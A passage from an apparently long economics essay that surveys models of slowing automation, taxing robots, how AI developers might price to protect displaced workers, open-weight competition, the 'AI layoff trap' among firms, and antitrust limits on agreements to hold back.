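Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue for slowing automation even if society does not want to redistribute. In their model, displaced workers' incomes fall early in the transition and partly recover once they find new work. The market fails because these workers cannot borrow against that recovery. Firms, meanwhile, weigh present costs against future profits at the market interest rate.

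Suppose automating a task today costs its workers $100 this year and brings them $115 in five years. At an interest rate of 2 percent, the later sum is worth $104 today, so the change looks worthwhile. A worker who has run out of savings and would gladly borrow at 10 percent values the $115 at only $71. Firms don't account for this difference, so they automate too early.

When Beraja and Zorzi fit their model to American data, the best policy lengthens the half-life of automation, the time it takes to reach half its final level, from 16 years to 22. The tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 6.5 or 7 percent over a decade, then falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption. Other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent, which leaves society 0.20 percent better off.

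This gain is small, and its size depends on how the model is built. In the working-paper version, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) put it at 4 percent, twenty times as much. The estimate varies less within the published model, where lower savings raise the gain to 0.24 percent and software that wears out twice as fast lowers it to 0.19 percent. The gain also grows if wages in the two kinds of occupation diverge faster than they did after 1980. This reason for delay would disappear if displaced workers could borrow freely or received enough help early on.

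A third argument comes from *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017). In its model, workers choose a routine or non-routine occupation before they start work and can never switch. The government wants to help routine workers but sees only people's incomes. If it pays generous benefits to low earners, better-paid workers can cut their hours to qualify. A tax on robots narrows the wage gap and makes cutting hours less tempting, so the government can be more generous to routine workers.

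The 2020 revision of the paper puts the best tax on robots at 5.1 percent for the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent for the next and 0.6 percent for the third. After that, the workers who chose their occupations before the change have retired, and the tax should be zero. The economists estimate that robots already faced an effective tax of 1.8 percent under American law after 2017. Their result depends on the government committing to this schedule. In every later decade it would be tempted to renew the tax for whoever was then in routine work, and young people who expected this would have less reason to train for anything else. The railways' 1937 rule, which went on protecting each new fireman, shows how hard it can be to let protection lapse.

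All three models yield a temporary tax that starts between 5 and 16 percent. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) also proposes an automation tax, but its purpose is to charge firms for the sales their rivals lose when laid-off workers spend less.

### Why the reallocation rate matters

The value of delay depends on how long workers would otherwise be stuck. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 jobs, and a machine can do each one for $10,000 a year less. Everyone has 20 years left to work, and those who move to another occupation lose nothing. Once the machine arrives, those who stay must accept $10,000 a year less in pay. If employers delay the machine, customers pay an extra $10,000 a year for each job. Part of that goes to the original workers who remain, and the rest goes to newcomers who replace those who leave, though the newcomers could have earned as much elsewhere.

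| Reallocation rate (percent a year) | Average loss per worker without delay | Share of the cost of a five-year delay that reaches the original workers | The same for a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | $155,000 | 94% | 88% |
| 10 | $86,000 | 79% | 63% |
| 20 | $49,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 40 | $25,000 | 43% | 25% |

When workers leave at a rate of 2.7 percent, they face large losses, and they receive nearly everything that customers give up during a five-year delay. At 20 percent, their losses are less than a third as large, and over a third of what customers give up doesn't reach them. At every rate, a smaller share reaches them when the delay is longer. Because the original workers never receive the whole amount, delay can be worthwhile only if a dollar does more good for them than for customers, because they are poorer or cannot borrow.

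Lehr and Restrepo find a similar threshold for Colombia's trade reform, which cut tariffs steeply between 1990 and 1992. They estimate that workers left the formerly protected industries at about 3 percent a year. A reform that fast would have been right only if workers had left at about 20 percent a year. No one has made the same calculation for AI, but a rate several times higher than 2.7 percent would greatly weaken the case for a long delay.

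Estimates of how quickly workers leave depend on which moves economists count. Beraja and Zorzi start from the 10 percent of Americans who changed occupation each year around 1980, a figure that includes moves between jobs equally exposed to automation. When they lower it to 7.2 percent to reflect more recent data, displaced workers gain more from the tax and other workers lose more, but the overall gain stays at 0.20 percent. The most important factor in their model is how sharply workers have to cut their spending before their incomes recover.

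None of these three models allows for queues for retraining, but Levy Yeyati's does. Levy Yeyati calculates that completing the main phase of adoption in 4.4 years instead of 14.6 is better only if the technology still has at least 7.2 percent to add to labour productivity, or 12 percent if time outside the labour force is counted as having no value.

Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with estimates of what AI might add. One estimate, based on the hours workers report saving, is 1.4 percent, and two OECD scenarios give 4.1 and 9.4 percent. Only the 9.4 percent estimate would justify the faster path, and only on the lower threshold. But the threshold depends on how much work AI eventually takes over, which the main calculation assumes is 35 percent. At 25 percent, the threshold falls to 3.8 percent and both OECD scenarios exceed it, while at 45 percent it rises to 9.9 percent and neither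 does.

The model also gives a rough estimate of what workers lose when a single firm automates early. Displacing one more worker at the peak of the slow transition costs workers as a whole 2.51 years of average earnings, while doing it five years later costs 1.22 (both discounted to the start of the transition). Waiting therefore saves workers 1.29 years of earnings, of which 0.83 goes to other people in the retraining queue. If average earnings are $60,000 and the discount rate is the model's 4 percent, installing a machine five years sooner is worthwhile only if it saves at least about $23,000 a year for each worker it displaces, though a firm that ignores workers' losses would install it early for any saving.

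### The cost of cheaper goods arriving late

Delay makes everyone wait for cheaper goods, including customers poorer than the workers it protects. Lehr and Restrepo's results support this objection. They find that if the technology improved 50 percent more slowly, welfare would fall by 0.42 percent, even with no tax in place to help the disrupted workers. Slower progress supports those workers' wages, as a tax would, but it leaves the economy with less to share and doesn't raise revenue that the government could distribute.

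A deployer that chooses to leave a machine unused collects nothing, and its customers go on paying the old price. A developer that charges more for the machine collects extra revenue and could pass some of it on to displaced workers. Delay alone can still do good if workers cannot borrow. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the government returns the revenue from a tax on automation to the firms, so the benefit comes from the slower pace and not from spending the revenue.

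The best reply to the objection is that a new technology often starts out only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces, so customers lose little if it arrives a few years late, and workers gain time to save and move. This is why Lehr and Restrepo's policy can block automation entirely at first and allow it later. The English farmers' early threshing machines were also only slightly cheaper than labour. But when a technology is far cheaper than labour from the start, every year of delay is expensive.

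Critics of delay usually say it would be better to let the technology in and compensate the losers. All three models agree in principle, but governments have rarely managed to compensate them. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for every dollar American workers lost to import competition, payments from the federal programme for displaced workers rose by less than one cent. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements as valuable to displaced workers as their tax would cost about $19,000 each, or $1.1 trillion in total. Congress budgeted $551 million for the federal programme in 2022. Slower automation also has a cost, but because that cost is spread thinly over everyone else and appears in no budget, a slowdown is easier to adopt than a transfer and easier to continue for too long.

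The models leave out part of the objection because they treat everything the economy produces as a single good. A year's delay in cheaper parcel sorting therefore counts the same as a year's delay in a cheaper cancer test. For an automator deciding what to hold back, the difference between those delays could matter more than the reallocation rate.

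## Keeping the price of AI up

When a developer charges more for its AI, customers buy less of it, so people who do the same work face less competition and their wages fall less. If the AI's work is as good as a person's, its price also becomes the going rate for the job. A transcriber who used to earn $30 an hour can ask only $20 once an AI does the same hour's work for $20, and only $15 if the developer cuts the price to $15.

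Lehr and Restrepo's 2025 model gives formulas for the price a monopoly developer should charge if it cares about more than profit. That price is usually lower than a monopolist would normally choose.

### The pricing rule

A monopolist that wants only profit follows a standard rule:

(*P* − *MC*) / *P* = 1/*ε*

*P* is the price, *MC* is the marginal cost of supplying one more unit, and *ε* is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If *ε* is 4, a quarter of the price is profit over marginal cost, which is a markup of one third. A developer with other aims replaces the 1 with a number *M*:

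(*P* − *MC*) / *P* = *M*/*ε*

When *M* is 1, the developer behaves like any other monopolist. When it is 0, the developer sells at cost, and when it is above 1, the developer charges more than the price that maximises profit. If everyone in an occupation earns the same, *M* is:

*M* = 1 − *μ* + *μ* × *g* × (*n*/*q*) + *λ* × (*n*/*q*) / *y*

The 1 represents the profit motive. Subtracting *μ*, the weight the developer puts on the public's welfare, represents the efficiency motive and lowers the price so that more people can use the AI. The third term represents the distribution motive, where *g* measures how much more the developer values a dollar for the workers the AI competes with than for the average household. This term raises the price of an AI that competes with the poor and lowers the price of one that competes with the rich. The last term, with weight *λ*, represents the stability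 motive. It penalises percentage falls in pay, so it is larger when *y*, the workers' usual pay relative to the average, is low.

Both terms that protect workers depend on *n*/*q*, the amount of work people still do divided by the amount the AI does. These terms shrink as workers leave the occupation and as the AI's output grows.

### An AI at half the cost of a worker

In the base case, an AI does a job at half the cost of a worker and the elasticity of demand for the work is 3. The standard rule would give a markup of 50 percent, but at launch people still supply part of the work, so demand for the AI alone is more sensitive to price, with an elasticity of just over 4. A monopolist developer therefore charges a markup of about 32 percent, and the price of the work falls to about 66 percent of the old wage. If the developer sold at marginal cost, the price would fall to 50 percent.

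Lehr and Restrepo apply the formulas to 525 American occupations, assuming that an AI could do the work in each at half the cost. They do not predict which jobs AI will take over. A developer willing to give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the economy would charge a markup of about 15 percent. A developer that cares only about profit and stability would charge more than the profit-maximising markup, especially for AI that replaces low-paid workers.

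The table gives results with *μ* and *λ* set to 0.5 wherever those motives apply. The two stability rows come from applying the formula to workers who all earn the same.

| Developer's aims | Markup at launch | Price of the work at launch (share of old wage) | Price in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell at cost | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Profit and access | 15% | 58% | 60% |
| Profit only | 32% | 66% | 75% |
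| Profit and stability, workers on average pay | 39% | 69% | 75% |
| Profit and stability, workers on half of average pay | 50% | 75% | 75% |

The stability motive weakens as workers move to other work. Lehr and Restrepo assume that 4 percent of those who remain move each year, so half have left after about 17 years. For workers who earn half of average pay, the gap between the last row's markup and the ordinary monopolist's shrinks from 18 percentage points at launch to about 12 by then. In this case the cautious developer never lowers its price, and the gap narrows because the ordinary monopolist raises its price as it faces less competition from people.

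### Why a monopolist should mostly charge less

For example, in an occupation with a wage bill of $100 million a year, customers buy about three and a half times as much of the work at the monopoly price as they did before. If the developer cut its price to cost, they would buy eight times as much and gain about $84 million a year, while the workers would lose another $16 million and the developer would give up $40 million in profit. If the developer instead raised its price to 75 percent of the old wage, the workers would gain $9 million, but customers would lose $27 million and the developer $5 million.

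These sums are the basis for Lehr and Restrepo's main conclusion that a socially minded monopolist should use less of its market power, except perhaps in the first few years. A monopolist already restricts supply for its own profit, which protects workers at customers' expense. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that a social planner who cared equally about welfare and stability would set a markup of 7 percent on AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers and less than 1 percent on AI that replaces the best-paid. The planner would later remove both. They therefore oppose an extra tax on AI when a few firms control the supply. The models of the best speed of automation support a temporary tax, but in those models the technology's sellers compete.

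Concern for the poor hardly changes the price, even when AI replaces workers in low-wage jobs. Cashiers are among the lowest-paid 5 percent of occupations, yet the average cashier lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households have no earnings to protect. If the developer uses the income weights implicit in the American tax system, an extra dollar for workers in the lowest-paid jobs is worth only about one cent more than a dollar for the average household, which adds 0.1 percentage points to the markup. Even a developer with ten times that preference for the poor would add only about one percentage point.

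The stability motive matters more in low-paid jobs, because the same loss is a larger share of a small wage. A developer that weighs all four motives charges a markup of 33 percent on AI that replaces low-paid workers and 15 percent on AI that replaces highly paid ones. The first markup gives about the ordinary monopoly price, and the second gives a much lower price.

Cheaper AI weakens the case for restraint further. If the AI costs a fifth of the old wage instead of half, the work would pay about 29.6 percent of that wage under an ordinary monopolist's price. It would pay 30 percent if the developer also cared about stability and the workers earned half of average pay. The AI's output would be so large relative to the workers' that customers and the developer would lose far more from a higher price than the workers would gain. Keeping pay for the work at 75 percent of the old wage would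 cost the developer 79 percent of its profit, compared with 14 percent when the AI costs half as much as a worker. Lehr and Restrepo's formula therefore gives workers the least protection when their losses are largest.

Competition shifts the emphasis from access to protection. With several equal developers, the profit term in the formula shrinks in proportion to their number, while the terms that protect workers stay the same. Once the price is close to cost, a small increase wastes little, because most of what customers lose goes to workers and developers. In the base case, five equal developers that cared only about profit would charge a markup of about 6 percent, slightly less than the planner's 7 percent for the lowest-paid jobs.

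The market may already be about that competitive. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), an analysis of language model prices, finds that a standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized firms to about five. Developers sell different products, so they can probably charge more than five identical firms could. But the argument for lowering the price depends on a monopoly that may no longer exist.

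### Testing the assumptions

The most important number in the base case is an elasticity of 3, which Lehr and Restrepo take from research on trade in differentiated goods. They cite related estimates of 1.4 to 4 for how easily employers substitute college graduates for other workers, and one of 2.1 for broad occupations. They chose a higher figure because their occupations are narrower.

If the elasticity were 1.4, the monopoly price at launch would stay at about 70 percent of the old wage. The recommendation to charge less would still hold, but cutting the price to cost would bring customers only about $2 for every dollar the workers lost, compared with more than $5 in the base case.

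The value of 3 may be too high. Lehr and Restrepo point out that, at the long-run markup of 50 percent, output per worker would rise 2.4-fold if an AI cost half as much as a worker. That is close to the doubling that one experiment found in writing tasks. At the launch markup of 32 percent, output per worker would rise 3.5-fold, well above the experiment's result and far above the 15 percent gain that another study found in customer service.

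*State of AI* (2026) finds that on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, a 10 percent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. The comparison is across models that differ in quality, so it cannot show how much more transcription or legal work people would buy if the price fell. It does suggest that customers consider more than price when they choose a model.

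The model also leaves out the worst harms to displaced workers. Nobody in it becomes unemployed. People either stay in the occupation at a lower wage or leave it, and the formula counts no further loss once they leave. The weight on each household's income is also fixed, so a dollar is worth no more to a cashier after a pay cut than before it. The studies of job loss found that a minority of workers suffer very large losses, and a model that counted those losses would support more protection. Such a model might not support a higher price, though, because a high price helps everyone still in the occupation, including people who would have managed well without it.

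Direct payments to workers could do better. In the base case, at the monopoly price, the developer earns about $40 million in the first year and the workers lose about $34 million. The developer could therefore compensate them in full and keep a few million dollars, though that might not cover the cost of developing the AI. Lehr and Restrepo do not consider this option, because the developer in their model can change only how much AI it supplies.

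Restrepo sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, as the paper discloses. An argument against taxing AI suits developers, and they would lose only part of their profit by following the advice to charge less. In the base case, a developer that values both profit and access still earns about $33 million in the first year, compared with about $40 million at the monopoly price. Readers can check the published formulas, so the greater risk of bias is in the choice of question. The model has the developer decide how much protection workers get, and leaves out the union or government that might otherwise set the terms.

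### When a higher price does not help displaced workers

Athey and Scott Morton are more sceptical about high prices in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research paper. In their main model, a country imports AI from a foreign monopolist, which charges each firm a usage fee for every unit of output and sometimes a fixed access fee. Firms that adopt the AI no longer need unskilled labour, and the displaced workers crowd into the rest of the economy, where their wages fall.

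Once firms have adopted the AI, a slightly higher usage fee does not lead them to rehire anyone. They pass the fee on to customers, so displaced workers pay higher prices as well as having lost their old jobs. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm". Their result differs from Lehr and Restrepo's because they assume that nobody still does the old work, so a higher fee cannot support wages in that occupation.

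The monopolist's price is limited because firms could go back to hiring people. If there is no access fee and a firm needs the same skilled labour either way, it will pay no more for the AI than the displaced workers would cost it now. If those workers earned $40,000 a year before the AI arrived but would now accept $30,000, the AI that replaces one of them can cost at most $30,000 a year. The monopolist usually charges this maximum, which rises when displaced workers can earn more elsewhere and falls as each additional firm adopts the AI and pushes wages down.

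An access fee lowers the limit on the usage fee:

highest usage fee = *H* × (*F* / (*F* + *A*))^(1/(*σ* − 1)) − *S*

*H* is the cost of making a unit of output with people at current wages, and *S* is the cost of the skilled labour the AI still needs. *F* is the firm's other fixed costs, *A* is the access fee, and *σ* measures how readily customers switch between firms' products. If *H* is $50,000, *S* is $20,000 and *σ* is 3, an access fee equal to 21 percent of *F* lowers the highest usage fee from $30,000 to about $25,500. The monopolist can raise one fee when a regulator caps the other, so Athey and Scott Morton suggest regulating both and helping displaced workers into productive jobs elsewhere.

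Higher fees can raise unskilled wages, however, if the rest of the economy needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions. Part of the harm arises because the monopolist is foreign and its profits leave the country. Some of that money would stay in the United States, where several leading developers are based, but it might not go to the displaced workers. Judging by the two models, a high price helps people who still compete with the AI for the same work and can hurt those it has already replaced.

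### Whether a developer could hold its price

AI prices have been falling faster than is assumed in any of these models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises research by Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI. The research found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for four hundredths of a cent.

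At that rate, an AI that costs half as much as a worker would cost less than 4 percent of the old wage a year later. To keep the price of the work at 66 percent of that wage, the developer would need a markup of more than 1,600 percent. These figures exaggerate the problem, because customers also have to pay for integrating the AI and checking its output. If those tasks made up half the initial cost and got no cheaper, the AI would cost 27 percent of the old wage after a year, and the developer would need a markup of about 145 percent. That is still several times the 32 percent it would have chosen for profit at launch.

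*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the price of AI falls by a factor of about three to a thousand a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Nils Lehr, in a comment on the article by Roodman and Bye, pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall is a subsidy to users. If so, developers have been speeding up automation by selling below their full costs, and charging enough to break even would be a form of restraint.

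Developers can charge more for their newest models, at least for a while. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, prices halve about every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models, but flagship prices show almost no trend. Models that reason at length before answering cost 31.5 times as much on average as those that do not. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls 66 percent a quarter at first and 32 percent a quarter two years later. They suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium before competition and better technology bring the price down.

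Much of that competition comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't keep the price up after release, because any company with enough computing power can offer the same model for little more than the cost of running it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models' scores on a common index as of 3 December. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had matched a score that a proprietary model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

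The lag depends on the kind of work. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag for computer security tasks. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the lag at a year or less for models that can run on a consumer graphics card, so some of these rivals do not need a data centre.

It is less clear that the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the previous one. Raschka's figures don't fall steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Most of the evidence fits a lag of two to six months. If 4 percent of exposed workers change occupation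 each year, as Lehr and Restrepo assume, only about 1 percent would do so in 93 days.

Some customers stay with an expensive model even when a cheaper one is good enough. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that users still pay several times the open-model price for closed models, partly because switching is costly and some of them want a supplier they can hold accountable. It also finds that open models match closed ones on several valuable tasks, and that some American firms have moved work to Chinese models to save money. Customers who stay protect a developer's profits better than they protect workers, because an employer that wants to replace its staff can choose the cheaper model, and the staff then have to compete with that model's price.

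Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because the leading developers' own models are also getting much cheaper to run at any given level of performance. The savings could help those developers keep their customers, but only if they lower their prices, which would not help wages.

A developer could instead use its lead to raise money for the workers. In the base case, charging the monopoly price for three months would earn it about $10 million in profit from an occupation with a wage bill of $100 million. If a rival then sold the same AI at cost, the workers would lose about $46 million over the full year, so the developer's entire profit would cover less than a quarter of that.

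## Why rivals and competition law make restraint hard to sustain

A firm that keeps staff it could replace with a machine has higher costs than a rival that replaces them. If the rival cuts its prices, the first firm loses customers, and the workers it meant to protect may lose their jobs anyway. Firms could avoid this by agreeing to hold back together, as the Pacific dock employers did under a single coastwide contract. But each firm can gain by leaving the pact, and in the United States a pact among rivals may be illegal unless they make it with a union.

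### The layoff trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas start from the fact that workers are also customers, so when one firm lays people off, its rivals lose sales. This loss is a demand externality, a cost that the firm causes but mostly does not pay. In their model, this could lead firms to automate so much that their own profits fall.

The model has *N* identical firms, and each decides what share of its tasks to automate with AI. Every automated task displaces one worker and saves *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and the adjustment cost, *k*, sets how steeply the expense of installing AI rises as they go further. The demand loss, *ℓ*, is how much the industry's sales fall for each displaced worker. It equals the wage, times the share of lost pay that the worker never recovers from a new job or benefits, times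 the share of income workers spend on the industry's product.

In one of the paper's examples, the wage is 1 and the AI costs 0.3 per task, so *s* is 0.7. Workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay and spend half their income on the product, so *ℓ* is 1 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. There are seven firms, and *k* is 1.

The seven firms split the industry's sales equally. A firm that automates one more task therefore bears a seventh of the demand loss, or 0.05, and its rivals bear the other 0.30. It keeps automating until the cost of installing AI uses up the rest of the saving:

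chosen rate = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k* = 0.65

If the firms wanted to maximise their joint profit, they would count the whole demand loss:

cooperative rate = (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k* = 0.35

So each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, although all seven would earn more if they all automated 35 percent. Foresight doesn't help, because under the first formula a firm earns most at 65 percent whatever the other six do.

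If each firm started with a wage bill of $100 million, automating 35 percent of tasks would add $6.1 million to its profit, and automating 65 percent would add only $1.6 million. Workers' total income would fall by about a quarter at the lower rate and by almost half at the higher one.

Competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would choose an automation rate of 35 percent because it would bear the whole loss, while two firms would choose about 53 percent and 70 firms nearly 70 percent. More capable AI also widens the gap. If AI produces more per task than a person, each firm expects to win customers from its rivals by automating further, but when all firms do so, their market shares stay the same.

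Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax of 0.30 on each automated task, equal to the loss it imposes on rivals. Firms would then automate 35 percent of tasks. But they would gain from the tax only if the government returned the money to them. Otherwise each firm would pay $10.5 million and end up $4.4 million worse off than if nobody had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather see the revenue go to displaced workers, and think a mix of short-term payments and longer-term retraining would probably work best. Successful retraining would produce a lasting increase in the share of pay that workers recover, and so reduce the tax needed in later years. They also warn that a tax in one country could push work abroad.

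### Severance and profit-sharing

Severance pay narrows the gap by discouraging automation and giving displaced workers money to spend. To close the gap completely, severance would have to replace all the income a worker loses. In the example, that lost income is 0.7, the same as the whole cost saving, so no firm would automate.

By the same formulas, a smaller compulsory severance payment would meet the original target. At about 0.32 per task, it would bring firms down to automating 35 percent, much as the tax would. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would still count a gap, because firms that had to pay severance would jointly prefer to automate only about 19 percent.

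Profit-sharing would limit automation much less. Even if firms gave their workers all their profits, they would still automate 61 percent of tasks. No firm would share profits voluntarily, because it would get back only about 7 cents of each dollar. Workers would spend half of that dollar on the industry's product, and the firm would receive a seventh of that spending.

### Why pacts among firms unravel

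Suppose some of the seven firms agree to choose the automation rate that maximises their combined profit. They consider the sales they cost each other but ignore the losses of firms outside the pact. The table shows how much automation adds to the profit of a firm with an original wage bill of $100 million.

| Firms in the pact | Share of tasks members automate | Gain per member | Gain per firm outside |
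|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $1.6 million |
| 3 | 55% | $2.1 million | $3.1 million |
| 4 | 50% | $2.8 million | $4.6 million |
| 5 | 45% | $3.6 million | $6.6 million |
| 6 | 40% | $4.8 million | $9.1 million |
| 7 | 35% | $6.1 million | – |

A pact of any size helps everyone, but it helps outsiders most. A member of the five-firm pact earns $3.6 million. If it left and the other four adjusted, it would earn $4.6 million. The largest pact that no member would gain by leaving has three firms, and it barely slows automation.

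These figures assume that firms choose once. If they choose again each year, they can punish a firm that cheats. A firm that secretly breaks the seven-firm pact gains $4.5 million a year until the others notice. If they then abandon the pact, the cheating firm loses $4.5 million a year from then on. At a discount rate of 10 percent, cheating pays only if it goes unnoticed for more than about seven years.

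Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that such threats would work, because firms cannot see how much their rivals have automated and cannot easily undo an investment in AI. The second reason is weak, since a threat only has to deter cheating. A better reason is that the other six firms might not carry out the threat, since each would earn $4.8 million by continuing without the cheating firm and only $1.6 million by giving up.

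The two also argue that collective bargaining fails for the same reason as voluntary pacts. But they model a firm's deal with its own workers separately from a deal among firms, and leave out sectoral bargaining, which sets terms for every employer in an industry. The dock unions had members at every terminal who could see which machines arrived, and arbitrators could enforce the contract. A sectoral contract could also include a levy of 0.30 per automated task. If the money went to displaced workers, firms would automate about 37 percent of tasks.

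### How far to trust the model

The example's least realistic assumption is that workers spend half their income on their own industry's product. Longshoremen do not buy stevedoring, and call-centre staff buy very little customer service. If workers spent 1 percent of their income on the industry's product, firms acting separately would automate 69.9 percent of tasks and would jointly prefer 69.3 percent. Lost sales would then give firms almost no reason to form a pact.

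The model makes more sense for a whole economy, where workers' spending returns to employers as a group. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that looking at one sector understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. They have a point, but it also means that the firms in one industry cannot solve the problem among themselves, and an economy has far too many firms to agree on a pact.

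The share of lost pay that workers recover matters just as much. Past job losses left workers with much better recoveries than the 30 percent in the example, at about 75 percent in Pennsylvania and 90 percent in Denmark and Sweden. Keeping the other numbers the same gives:

| Share of lost pay recovered | Rate firms choose | Rate that maximises joint profit | Tax per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 35% | 0.30 |
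| 75% | 68% | 58% | 0.11 |
| 90% | 69% | 65% | 0.04 |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 120% | 71% | 80% | −0.09 |

With a recovery like Pennsylvania's, about two thirds of the gap disappears. If displaced workers find better-paid jobs, as in the last row, each firm's automation raises its rivals' sales, firms automate too little, and the right policy is a subsidy rather than a tax. AI could displace so many people at once that they recover less than displaced workers did in the past, and the tax would then be closer to the one in the first row.

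Economists and investors disagree about which case is more likely. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, argues that technology creates new work as it destroys old work (Fortune, 2026). The economist Anton Korinek replies that artificial general intelligence would not be another Industrial Revolution. The early evidence is mixed. Stanford researchers found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16 percent relative to other workers after ChatGPT's release, but entry-level jobs grew where AI assists people.

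The basic version of the model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's product. Changing this assumption alone makes little difference: if owners spent half their profits there, as workers do with their pay, firms would still automate 61 percent. The model also assumes that none of the money firms pay for AI and its installation returns to the industry, even though the engineers and chipmakers who receive it buy things too. If they also spent half of it on the industry's product, automation would no longer reduce demand. The trap therefore depends on the money going to people who save more of it than workers do or spend it in other industries.

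Lower prices weaken the claim that too much automation harms everyone. In the model, the industry produces the same amount however much it automates, so when spending falls, the price falls. If firms automate 65 percent of tasks instead of 35 percent, buyers as a group pay $10.5 million less per firm for the same goods, and each firm's profit is $4.5 million lower. Firms and buyers together are $6 million better off, but workers lose $21 million in pay, so the case for restraint rests on the workers' losses. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare understates what consumers gain from more productive AI.

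In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht disputes an essay that describes AI layoffs as a spiral with "no natural brake". He argues that prices are the brake, because they fall when supply rises and people then buy more. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites that essay, and the paper's model lacks this brake because a lower price never leads the industry to produce and sell more. Cheaper goods would soften the loss of demand but would do little for someone who had lost most of their income.

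Scott Santens, who campaigns for a universal basic income, objects to the finding that such an income cannot correct the problem. The model assumes that everyone receives a fixed sum whether or not they have a job, so the income cannot affect a firm's decision to replace one more worker. Santens argues that a basic income would also let people retrain or wait for a good job, and so recover a larger share of their lost pay. He cites a study of Alaska's annual dividend, which found no effect on overall employment and a small rise in part-time work. This suggests that a basic income need not reduce employment, but it doesn't show that people who lose a job end up in better ones.

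Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas had already cautioned that their result does not cover every form of basic income, and they call basic income a complement to the tax. They have also softened their claims. The March 2026 abstract says that only an automation tax can eliminate the problem, but the version that Ganz (2026) quoted that August in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I* omits the word "only". Ganz, an essayist, reads the model as a restatement of Marx's idea that competition forces each firm to do things that harm capitalists as a class.

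No one has yet observed the trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that it would show up as falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and that displacement has not been large or fast enough to produce this. They show, however, that firms are cutting jobs quickly. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

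### Rents and broken promises

Competition also limits what a firm can pay its displaced workers. The bottling plant that replaced 40 people with a machine saved $1.4 million a year and could afford to pay them $1 million. If every rival installs the same machine and cuts its prices by the full saving, the plant has to match them and has no gain left to share. Only a firm that earns rents, meaning profits above the competitive level, can keep a promise to share its savings for long.

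Until about 1980, federal rules limited entry into American trucking and kept freight rates high, and members of the Teamsters union received much of the benefit. Deregulation ended the industry's extra profits, and the economist Nancy Rose found that the Teamsters' wage premium over non-union drivers fell from about 50 percent to less than 30 percent. Workers who expect competition would do better to get money into a fund early than to accept a share of later profits.

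A firm may break its promises to workers even when it can afford to keep them. In *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (1988), Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued that many of a firm's obligations to its workers are implicit. Workers learn skills that are useful only to that employer, or accept low pay when young, because they trust managers to treat them well later. Once workers have done their part, shareholders would gain if the firm broke its side of the deal. Managers who value their reputation refuse, but a hostile buyer can replace them.

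Shleifer and Summers's main example was the airline TWA, which Carl Icahn took over in 1985. They estimated that members of three unions lost about one and a half times the premium that shareholders received for their shares. Later research suggests that this case was unusual. In 1990, Joshua Rosett studied union contracts at many companies and found that lost wages explained only a small part of takeover premiums. Breaking promises to workers is probably not the main reason for takeovers, though a takeover can still end those promises.

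An informal pledge not to replace staff with AI is exposed to the same risk. Staff who trust the pledge might help train the system, and a new owner could then dismiss them. Even a union contract may not bind the new owner. In *NLRB v. Burns* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that a company that takes over a unionised workforce may have to bargain with the union but is not automatically bound by the existing contract. Money already in an independent trust is safer than a pledge or a contract.

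### When an agreement to hold back is a cartel

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output without asking whether they did any good. Companies face criminal fines of up to $100 million, executives face up to ten years in prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

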